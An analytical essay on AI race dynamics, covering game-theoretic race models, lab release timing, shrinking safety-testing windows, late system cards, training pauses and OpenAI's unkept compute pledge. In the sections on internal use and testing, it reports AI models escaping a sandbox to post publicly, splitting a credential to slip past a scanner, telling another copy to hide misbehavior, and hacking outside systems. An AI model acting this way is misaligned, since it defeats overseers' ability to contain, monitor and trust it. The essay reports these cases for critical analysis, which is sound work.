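*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts the basic race model to two states building a dangerous military technology. It keeps enmity and the trade-off between performance and safety as they were. Its main addition is luck, so the state with the better performance is more likely to win but not certain to. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a performance lead improves a state's odds. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time at m = 1 and 98 percent at m = 20.

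Decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly improves a competitor's odds of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues think races become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. Once the estimates narrowed, American spending rose steeply and safety got a smaller share of the effort.

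Learning a rival's capability can lower the risk if it reveals a wide gap, because the states then compete less, or raise it if the states turn out to be close, because they then cut safety to win. In one worked example with high enmity, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

A mistaken estimate of a rival's capability can lead a state to take unnecessary risks. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a state has a capability of 1.0, its rival has 0.4, and enmity is 0.8. If both know this, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, wins, and runs a 25 percent risk of disaster. Now suppose the leader's intelligence agency wrongly puts the rival at 0.8. The gap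 appears to be only 0.2, so the leader cuts its safety level to 0.25 and runs a 75 percent risk, even though it would still have won at 0.75.

Underestimating the rival is no safer. If the agency estimates the rival at 0.2, the leader takes every precaution and its performance falls to zero. The rival expects a faster opponent, so it chooses a safety level of 0.15 and wins, with an 85 percent risk of disaster.

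The American missile build-up of the late 1950s is the main historical case of overestimation. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately expected them to have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with its own 40. The American total still passed 1,000 by 1965, so the false estimate can explain only the start of the build-up. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe the opposite situation, in which the Soviet Union openly revealed its capability by launching Sputnik and the United States sped up its own space program. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

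### When the state that is behind gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the decision to deploy more directly. Two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing, and −1 for both states if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the states and is always less than 1.

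Suppose a state that is behind is certain to lose the race if it waits. If it deploys the system it has, it has a 39 percent chance of winning, an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 50 percent chance of losing without a disaster. A disaster counts as a harm of 1, and losing counts as a harm equal to the level of enmity. With enmity at 0.6, the expected harm is 0.6 from waiting and 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.41 from deploying, so the state deploys. With enmity at 0.2, the expected harm is 0.20 from waiting and 0.21 from deploying, so it waits.

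In this model, the most dangerous rival is a hostile one that is behind but still has a real chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If it falls far enough behind, it gives up. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the rival causes a disaster, reasoning that is a version of the belief that one's own lead makes the world safer.

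When enmity is high, both models predict the most reckless behavior from the country that is behind. If American labs cut corners while they are well ahead of Chinese ones, state competition is a weaker explanation, unless officials or executives believe the gap is small.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster, and neither does if the chance is above about 20 percent. Research that lowered the chance from 21 to 16 percent would raise the overall risk because both states would start deploying that version. This is less likely with high enmity, because the states would already be deploying the dangerous version.

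### From government rivalry to a lab's release decision

These models treat a country as a single actor that both builds and deploys the technology. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model of the race between the United States and China, acknowledges that private companies may add more players to the real contest. Where companies decide when to release, state rivalry can influence that decision through the lab's leaders, who may want their country to win, or through government action. Governments can influence the decision in six main ways.

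Subsidies give a lab more resources to divide between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that, among companies, the effect depends on how many compete. Between states, it also depends on who gets the money. A subsidy that lets a hostile laggard catch up with the leader may make the laggard more careful, but one that gives a hopeless laggard a real chance may lead it to start taking risks.

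Government procurement can also reduce or increase risk. A government can refuse to buy an AI model until the lab has tested it for dangers that ordinary customers wouldn't pay to prevent. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Naudé and Dimitri in which public procurement reduces risk in a race within one country. But a large contract with a single winner and an early delivery date gives labs another reason to hurry.

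Deregulation should make labs less cautious wherever the old rule made them do something they would otherwise have skipped. Its supporters reply that rules that slow domestic labs let a foreign lab take the lead. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion to his paper on racing labs, examines that reply using a scenario in which a follower country is six months behind the leader and races throughout. The table shows the probability of a global catastrophe under several policies in the leading country. The results depend heavily on whether the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period or continues until the second does.

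| Policy in the leading country | Danger ends with the first country | Danger continues until the second finishes |
|---|---|---|
| No limits (full-speed race) | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| 25% of computing power for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 2.5% of computing power for capability research | 57% | 83% |
| 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
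| 12-month pause, with safety research continuing | 29% | 94% |

The monthly ceiling does worse than no rule because it slows the leader late, when its models are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to reach the same level. The rivalry argument is therefore a reasonable objection to that kind of rule, but not to making labs move computing power from customers to safety, which doesn't slow them at all. As the last column shows, no domestic policy makes the world safe if a careless follower keeps going.

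A government can order a release as easily as forbid one. It can also impose a common rule that competing labs would not adopt on their own. In Gan's model, such a rule would limit capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power if there were no foreign rival. When a foreign follower is racing, the best constant share is 2.5 percent, about forty times as much but far below the 50 percent that labs choose when they race each other commercially. The leader could stay ahead with as little as 0.85 percent, but the follower would then have longer to cause a catastrophe, and the global probability of one would rise from 57 to 72 percent. In this model, then, a foreign rival justifies only a small part of the labs' speed. However, the follower is weak. It gets most of its early progress from the leader's ideas, and its own research is equivalent to 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power.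 A stronger rival would leave the leader less room to slow down.

If a government classifies an AI model, independent testers and the public can't examine it, though the government may test it thoroughly itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of the race also predicts that secrecy increases risk unless the race is highly decisive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that share the risk of a disaster. According to Gan's summary of the result, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace.

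Export controls can give the leading country more time to be cautious. In Gan's model, the leader can pause for 12.0 months before losing its lead. Controls that cut the follower's own research speed by a quarter extend the pause to 13.5 months, and halving the flow of ideas to the follower extends it to 15.2 months. The probability of catastrophe falls from 29 percent to 24 and 18 percent respectively, but most of that reduction depends on the leader using the extra time to pause. The controls may also make the follower less cautious. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a hostile follower that can no longer catch up may deploy what it has, although it may give up if the gap becomes wide enough. Stafford and colleagues prefer reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in their model.

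### Why a government may hold a model back

Governments have their own reasons to delay a release, including the risk of theft. Stafford and colleagues note that criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons that the US government developed. Stolen cyberweapon code is already a weapon, unlike a stolen missile design, which the thief would still have to build.

A release can also help a rival learn. In Gan's scenario, ideas from the leader supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. He infers this figure from assumptions about the size of the lead and the time needed to catch up, not from measurements of what any foreign lab has learned. Rivals' ability to learn from releases still creates a dilemma for governments. If every lab published its findings immediately, domestic labs would have no incentive to race, according to Gan's earlier paper, but foreign labs would get the findings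 too.

Governments have more reason than labs to worry about misuse, because they answer to the people an attack would harm. But governments accept heavy losses at home when they think security requires it. Stafford and colleagues cite more than 15,000 deaths from aviation accidents on American soil as the military rushed to modernise its aircraft during the Second World War. Governments may also give little weight to harm abroad.

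Fear of theft or of helping a rival gives developers a reason to keep a model from outsiders, but much less reason to stop using it internally. A government that wants to keep its lead may encourage internal use. State competition could therefore delay public releases while making internal deployment riskier.

### How much danger would a government accept?

The payoffs in the model by Stafford and colleagues imply that a state certain to lose by waiting and certain to win by rushing will accept any risk of catastrophe smaller than e, the harm of defeat as a fraction of the harm of a catastrophe. A government that thinks defeat would be 30 percent as bad as a catastrophe would therefore accept a risk of up to 30 percent. If it also thinks the rival's system would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, waiting looks worse and the limit rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44 percent.

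Rendall and colleagues explain why officials might see the choice this way. Some people believe the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could dominate the world. That belief can create a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe and respond in kind. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, and they warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears.

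The calculation also assumes that defeat is certain and lasting. Some analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. If they are right, losing the race would do less harm, and a government should accept less danger to avoid losing.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) object that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to change what each state wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing while the other holds back, so both race. Katzke and Futerman argue that this race is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint even to racing alone, and races only if it expects the other to. Either joint restraint or a race can then be stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues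 that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium, depending on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled AI and technical uncertainty.

In an example from Gan's companion paper, whether a government has a reason to cheat on a pause depends on how likely it thinks a lone program is to cause a catastrophe. Each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 3.2 from advancing while the other pauses, 1.0 from a joint race and 0.6 from pausing alone. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma and assume a 20 percent chance of catastrophe when only one country advances. If that chance were above 34 percent and nothing else changed, advancing alone would be worth less than the joint pause, and the game would become a trust dilemma.

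If cheating pays, an agreement needs monitoring, and Gan finds that the agreement becomes harder to enforce over time. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret program that starts later catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, but only 5.7 months if it started two years later. The other side would then have less time to detect the program and respond, so deterrence requires more monitoring. With the monitoring costs in Gan's example, both countries would willingly keep the agreement for 18.9 months. Halving those costs extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling them prevents the agreement from starting. The agreement also can't start at the original costs if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months.

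Gan chose the national payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. When he uses the much higher risks from his own takeoff scenario, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would keep waiting even if its rival cheated, which means its threat to restart isn't credible. The risk of a shared catastrophe gives both governments a reason to cooperate, but it can also make their threats against cheating harder to believe.

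The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," a much smaller step than a monitored pause. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a different bargain, in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard gives up one risky technology. Each side keeps the deal because it benefits. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither very small nor very large.

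## Release dates and testing time

Race models predict that pressure shortens the time between building a system and deploying it. Launch dates are public, so anyone can check whether labs launch soon after their rivals do. Testing times are mostly private, and the known figures come from leaks, system cards and a few outside testers.

The table lists 46 flagship releases by five American labs from the release of GPT-4 to early December 2026. A flagship is a general-purpose model that the lab presented as its best on sale. The table also includes Claude Mythos Preview, although Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. It leaves out small and coding-only models, later variants of Gemini 4, and interim updates such as GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's entries start with Gemini.

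The last column gives the most recent rival flagship released in the previous 14 days, with the number of days between the two releases in brackets. The column also covers eight US government actions: the voluntary commitments of July 2023, the executive orders on AI of October 2023, January 2025 and December 2025, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the February 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's models, and the start and end of the Claude Fable 5 suspension in June 2026. A dash means the entry is unconfirmed.

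| Date | Model | Days since lab's last flagship | System card at launch; reported testing time | Rival launch or US action in previous 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 14, 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | first listed | Yes; six months | None |
| Mar 14, 2023 | Claude (Anthropic) | first listed | No | None |
| Jul 11, 2023 | Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 119 | Yes | None |
| Jul 18, 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | 144 | Yes | Claude 2 (7) |
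| Nov 3, 2023 | Grok-1 (xAI) | first listed | Short card | Executive order (4) |
| Dec 6, 2023 | Gemini 1.0 (Google) | first listed | Yes | None |
| Feb 15, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 71 | Yes | None |
| Mar 4, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 237 | Yes | None |
| Apr 18, 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) | 275 | Yes | None |
| May 13, 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 426 | 12 weeks late; about a week | None |
| Jun 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 108 | Yes | None |
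| Jul 23, 2024 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 96 | Yes | None |
| Aug 14, 2024 | Grok-2 (xAI) | 285 | No | None |
| Sep 12, 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 122 | Yes | None |
| Feb 5, 2025 | Gemini 2.0 (Google) | 356 | No | Executive order (13) |
| Feb 19, 2025 | Grok 3 (xAI) | 189 | No | Gemini 2.0 (14) |
| Feb 24, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 249 | Yes | Grok 3 (5) |
| Feb 27, 2025 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 168 | Yes | Claude 3.7 (3) |
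| Mar 25, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 48 | Three weeks late | None |
| Apr 5, 2025 | Llama 4 (Meta) | 256 | Yes | Gemini 2.5 (11) |
| Apr 16, 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 48 | Yes; days for some testers | Llama 4 (11) |
| May 22, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 87 | Yes | None |
| Jul 9, 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 140 | Six weeks late | None |
| Aug 7, 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 113 | Yes; three weeks (METR) | None |
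| Sep 29, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 130 | Yes | None |
| Nov 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 (Google) | 238 | Yes | None |
| Nov 24, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 56 | Yes | Gemini 3 (6) |
| Dec 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 126 | Yes | None |
| Feb 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 73 | Yes | None |
| Mar 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 84 | Yes | Order against Anthropic (6) |
| Apr 7, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 61 | Yes | None |
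| Apr 8, 2026 | Muse Spark (Meta) | 368 | – | Mythos Preview (1) |
| Apr 16, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 9 | Yes | Muse Spark (8) |
| Apr 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 49 | Yes; eight days (SecureBio) | Opus 4.7 (7) |
| May 28, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 42 | – | None |
| Jun 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 12 | – | None |
| Jul 8, 2026 | Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 364 | – | Suspension ends (8) |
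| Jul 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 77 | Yes | Grok 4.5 (1); suspension ends (9) |
| Jul 9, 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 92 | – | Grok 4.5 (1); suspension ends (9) |
| Sep 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 84 | – | None |
| Sep 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 56 | Yes | Fable 5.1 (2) |
| Sep 21, 2026 | Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 75 | – | None |
| Sep 29, 2026 | GPT-6.1 (OpenAI) | 26 | – | Grok 4.7 (8) |
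| Sep 30, 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 316 | – | GPT-6.1 (1) |
| Nov 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 69 | – | None |
| Nov 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 49 | – | Fable 5.2 (8) |

### Do launches follow rivals' launches?

Sixteen of the 46 launches came within 14 days after a rival's flagship, close to the roughly 15 expected if launch dates were random. The expected number comes from applying the earlier formula to each lab, separately for 2023–24 and 2025–26 because the pace rose, and adding up the results. For example, OpenAI's four rivals have launched 22 flagships in the 704 days since the start of 2025, which gives a 35 percent chance of at least one in any 14-day stretch.

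Only OpenAI stands out among the five labs. Seven of its ten flagship releases since January 2025 came within two weeks after a rival's. If its release dates were random, between three and four would be expected, and seven or more would occur about 3 percent of the time. For the other four labs combined, the count was 8 of 22, almost exactly what chance predicts.

The OpenAI result is fragile, though. Checking five labs makes it more likely that at least one will look unusual by chance. Also, one of the seven is GPT-5.6, which went on general sale a day after Grok 4.5 but had reached selected partners on June 26, before Grok 4.5 was released. Counting from June 26 leaves six out of ten, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about one time in ten.

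A two-week window can also miss real reactions. GPT-5.2 came 23 days after Gemini 3, so it counts as unprovoked. But The Verge reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had planned to release it later that month and moved the date up in response to Google, which suggests that commercial competition affected the timing. Labs can also hurry to release before a rival does. OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference in May 2024, and a count of earlier launches would not capture that.

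Six launches came within 14 days after one of the eight government actions, compared with about four expected. Three of the six took place on July 8 and 9, 2026, just after the Fable 5 suspension ended. Of those three, only GPT-5.6 has a known link to the government, which slowed its launch by requesting a limited first release.

Foreign launches are even harder to use as evidence. None of the 46 flagships came out within two weeks after DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. By 2026 Chinese labs were releasing models, large and small, so often that about three quarters of all days fell within two weeks after a Chinese launch. Fifteen of that year's 18 American flagships came out on such days, which is close to what we would expect if release dates were random. We therefore can't tell from dates alone whether American labs were responding to China.

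### From six months to a few weeks

The usual benchmark for testing time is the six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4. But Microsoft put an early version of the model into its Bing chatbot in February 2023, a month before the official launch, so some of the public was using it while testing was still going on.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week, and that staff had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners.

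In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter. Some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and one current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

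The complaint was about the thoroughness of testing as well as its speed. OpenAI had committed to building specially trained versions of its models to find out how much they could help someone make, for example, a biological weapon. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers had also worked on checkpoints, versions saved partway through development, rather than on the model customers would get. Both changes made deployment riskier by the standard of a lab's earlier practice and promises.

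The sources said OpenAI was hurrying for a commercial reason, to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The Investing.com summary also mentions DeepSeek, but as background and as a competitor in the market. It adds that OpenAI had announced $40 billion of new investment earlier the same month. The company wasn't short of cash, so the desire to beat rivals explains the hurry better than the need to pay bills.

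OpenAI disputed the criticism. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly by automating tests. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and pointed out that no standard requires the specially trained versions.

Later testing periods were longer than "days" but much shorter than six months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen, lists the dates. METR got its first checkpoint on July 10 and delivered preliminary results on August 1, six days before the launch. METR had two weeks to test a coding model that November, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

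Those numbers come from different testers doing different jobs, so they don't establish the steady decline they seem to show. The lab also doesn't always set the limit on testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because METR was short of capacity and already busy with a longer study of OpenAI's models.

In its 2026 survey, the institute asked companies how long any outside tester had continuous access before release. Only two answered, and both chose "more than two weeks", although the form also offered more than three weeks and more than five. OpenAI and Meta said they had given at least one tester a version with no training to refuse harmful requests, or a similarly unrestricted one. Google had switched off its safety filters for testers but kept the refusal training. Z.ai had commissioned no outside testing.

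Google also acknowledged making very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, without mentioning them in the model card. Anthropic and Meta said they had released the exact version they tested. The old complaint that companies test a different checkpoint from the one they release therefore still applies in some cases, though a small adjustment after testing is much less worrying than a month of further training.

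Frequent releases make long tests hard to schedule. OpenAI's six flagships of 2026 came 57 days apart on average. If each had received six months of testing, the company would have been testing about three models at any time, all older than the one its staff were using. Shorter tests are defensible for a routine update, because each model now differs less from the last and testers can concentrate on what has changed. This is the best argument for them, but it does not hold for a model with a new ability, such as GPT-6 Astra's skill at breaking into computers.

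### Can automation replace time?

Heidecke's point about automation has become stronger since 2025. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject. That is about 80 years of work for one AI chip, or about a month for a thousand. OpenAI says it tested the safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release. A few weeks of testing in 2026 can include more attacks than six months did in 2023.

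A search for jailbreaks can be done quickly because each attempt is short and a computer can run thousands at once. Other tests can't be sped up this way. If a model is meant to work on one task for a week, testers have to run it for a week, read what it did, fix any problems and run it again. An eight-day testing period leaves room for only one such run. Testers also need time to think of some dangers. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

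More testing time wouldn't settle everything. When METR (2026) evaluated Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw written reasoning. METR found that the model often showed awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI's own monitoring had found attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior.

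METR worries that a clean test result for a later model would be ambiguous, because the model might behave better or might have learned to avoid detection. In METR's view, testing just before release can't distinguish between the two, because that requires deep access to the lab's internal systems. An extra month with the finished model would help less than seeing how it behaved during training.

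OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on its findings before METR could publish it, a condition that affects all such evidence.

### System cards that came late or not at all

A lab in a hurry can also launch first and publish its safety results afterwards. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its system card in August, 12 weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI published no card for Grok-2 or Grok 3 when it launched them, and published one for Grok 4 six weeks after launch.

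Google's explanation to TechCrunch was that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release. OpenAI made a similar argument in April 2025, when it launched GPT-4.1 without a system card and said it wasn't a frontier model. People outside the companies could use both models at the time. If a lab decides which releases its promise to publish covers, it can keep that promise while releasing models without documentation.

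When a lab publishes a model's system card after release, outside experts can't point out gaps in the testing before the public has the model. A late card doesn't prove that the lab skipped tests, because writing up results takes time. Commercial pressure explains the known cases better than state competition does. No government had asked for these launches, and secrecy for national security wouldn't explain why the cards for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 appeared weeks after release.

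xAI is harder to place. It published little from the start, so its conduct didn't get worse under pressure. A young company trying to catch up might skip the paperwork for commercial reasons, or its leaders might simply not value it.

### Internal use before outside tests

Even when a company publishes a model card on time, it may already have been using the model widely. OpenAI said in its survey answer that its outside testers finished only after broad internal use. One other company, apparently Meta, answered that its outside tests came before such use, and the rest left the question blank.

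METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for testing models before and during training rather than treating them as safe until release. Staff can misuse a powerful unreleased model, the model can act against its instructions while it has access to the lab's own systems, and thieves can steal it as soon as it exists.

A 2026 case illustrates both the danger and the argument for early internal use. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The model could work alone for very long periods, and some staff had begun to use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model was then told to post some results only to the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet,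 and then posted the results to a public website. On another task, it sought other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked an access credential, the model split it in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them later.

OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of these incidents. The company stopped its staff from using the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so labs should combine testing with limited, closely watched use.

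That is a reasonable argument for a small trial, but a weaker one for the order OpenAI reported in the survey, in which broad internal use began before outsiders had finished testing. The trial also had effects outside OpenAI, since other researchers had copied the model's method before OpenAI took the post down.

By July 20, at least two months after this model's first internal use, the public still had no access to it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a public release unless the lab also delays development and internal use, and gives Mythos as an example. If only the public release waits, which can look like caution from outside, the lab's staff keep using the model to build the next one while everyone else knows less about what AI can do.

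State competition can produce such a gap, but so can a commercial race, because a lab wants to use its best model for its own research as soon as possible. The length of the gap doesn't show which one caused it.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules. It says in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model had to pass behavioral tests before staff could use it. This improves on the practice in the survey, although OpenAI runs the tests itself.

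### When labs held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and said it had no plans to release the model to the public, citing its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could repair their systems first, and later extended access to about 200.

The restriction kept Anthropic's best model off general sale for nine weeks, and the company has published no estimate of the lost revenue. It also promised partners up to $100 million in free use, valued at its own prices. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, which is built on a model of the same class and has safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model.

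Withholding Mythos cost Anthropic less than it might appear. The company launched Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later, so customers still had something new to buy. Industry estimates put Mythos at about 8 trillion parameters, compared with 5 trillion for Fable 5, and a lab loses less by withholding a model that is expensive to run. The announcement was also very good advertising. Some outside researchers thought it exaggerated the danger. In one of Anthropic's tests on browser software, Mythos took full control in 72.4 percent of attempts, but in fewer than 5 percent after two easily exploited bugs were removed.

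Even so, Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, which suggests the danger was real. Anthropic waited to sell the model, although profit pressure should lead a lab with the strongest product to sell it. It could wait partly because no rival was selling an equivalent, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows. Despite the restriction, unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement.

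OpenAI paused only part of its training in August 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Separately, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the account on August 18, though smaller training runs continued.

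The company gave two reasons. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's own safety framework. It used the time to seal off its research computers and extend its monitoring.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a set of experiments that needs 1,000 chips would need about 200 more for monitoring. A less careful competitor could avoid this ongoing use of computing power.

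Anthropic disclosed a similar pause about two weeks later. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Anthropic did not say how much the pause cost, but moving 150 engineers took substantial effort away from product development.

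Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public, so they had a commercial reason to reassure investors. Nolan describes them as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down enough to lose customers. More than 1,100 employees of four labs had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable slowdowns.

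The pauses delayed training, but both companies kept launching models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the same week it announced its pause. OpenAI launched Astra two days later, 27 days after first determining that the model might be at the Critical level. Horne (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level and that paying customers would get it within a week.

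## Safety staff, computing power and budgets

A lab can become more or less careful without changing its launch schedule, by changing how many people and chips it assigns to safety. This allocation is the central choice in race models, but labs disclose very little about it. Most of the evidence comes from one promise by OpenAI, one headcount from a Chinese lab, and the accounts of former employees.

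### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over the next four years. The team's work would be in addition to the company's existing work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT.

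Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn, for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), that the team never got close to that share. The company's regular budget, which managers revised every quarter, gave it far less, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, puts the team's allocation at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

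OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said it could mean 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The reported allocation is compatible with the last reading, which is very generous to OpenAI.

The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even if fully kept, it would have given the team much less than a fifth of what OpenAI used. Suppose the company had 100 units in the first year and doubled that amount every year, using 1,500 units over four years. Giving the team 20 units a year would take 80 units, or 5.3 percent of the total, while giving it 5 a year would take 20 units, or 1.3 percent.

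OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the commitment was to safety work across the whole company. The announcement partly supports that reading, because it said many teams would contribute. But it also called Superalignment the company's main research bet on the problem and listed product safety as separate work.

Which reading was correct mattered less from May 2024, when OpenAI closed the team after about ten months. Goldman (2024) reported that the team's work would become part of broader research. The roughly 25 people still on the team moved to other jobs in the company.

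Leike resigned that week and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had earlier told the board that OpenAI was "prioritizing the product and revenue above all else", according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unofficial summary of the New Yorker article. His account points to profit pressure.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman then returned. Sutskever never came back to work, which they said left the team without the only member influential enough to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortages dated from the start. Product demand and office politics could both have contributed, since demand can make chips scarce while politics determines which teams get them.

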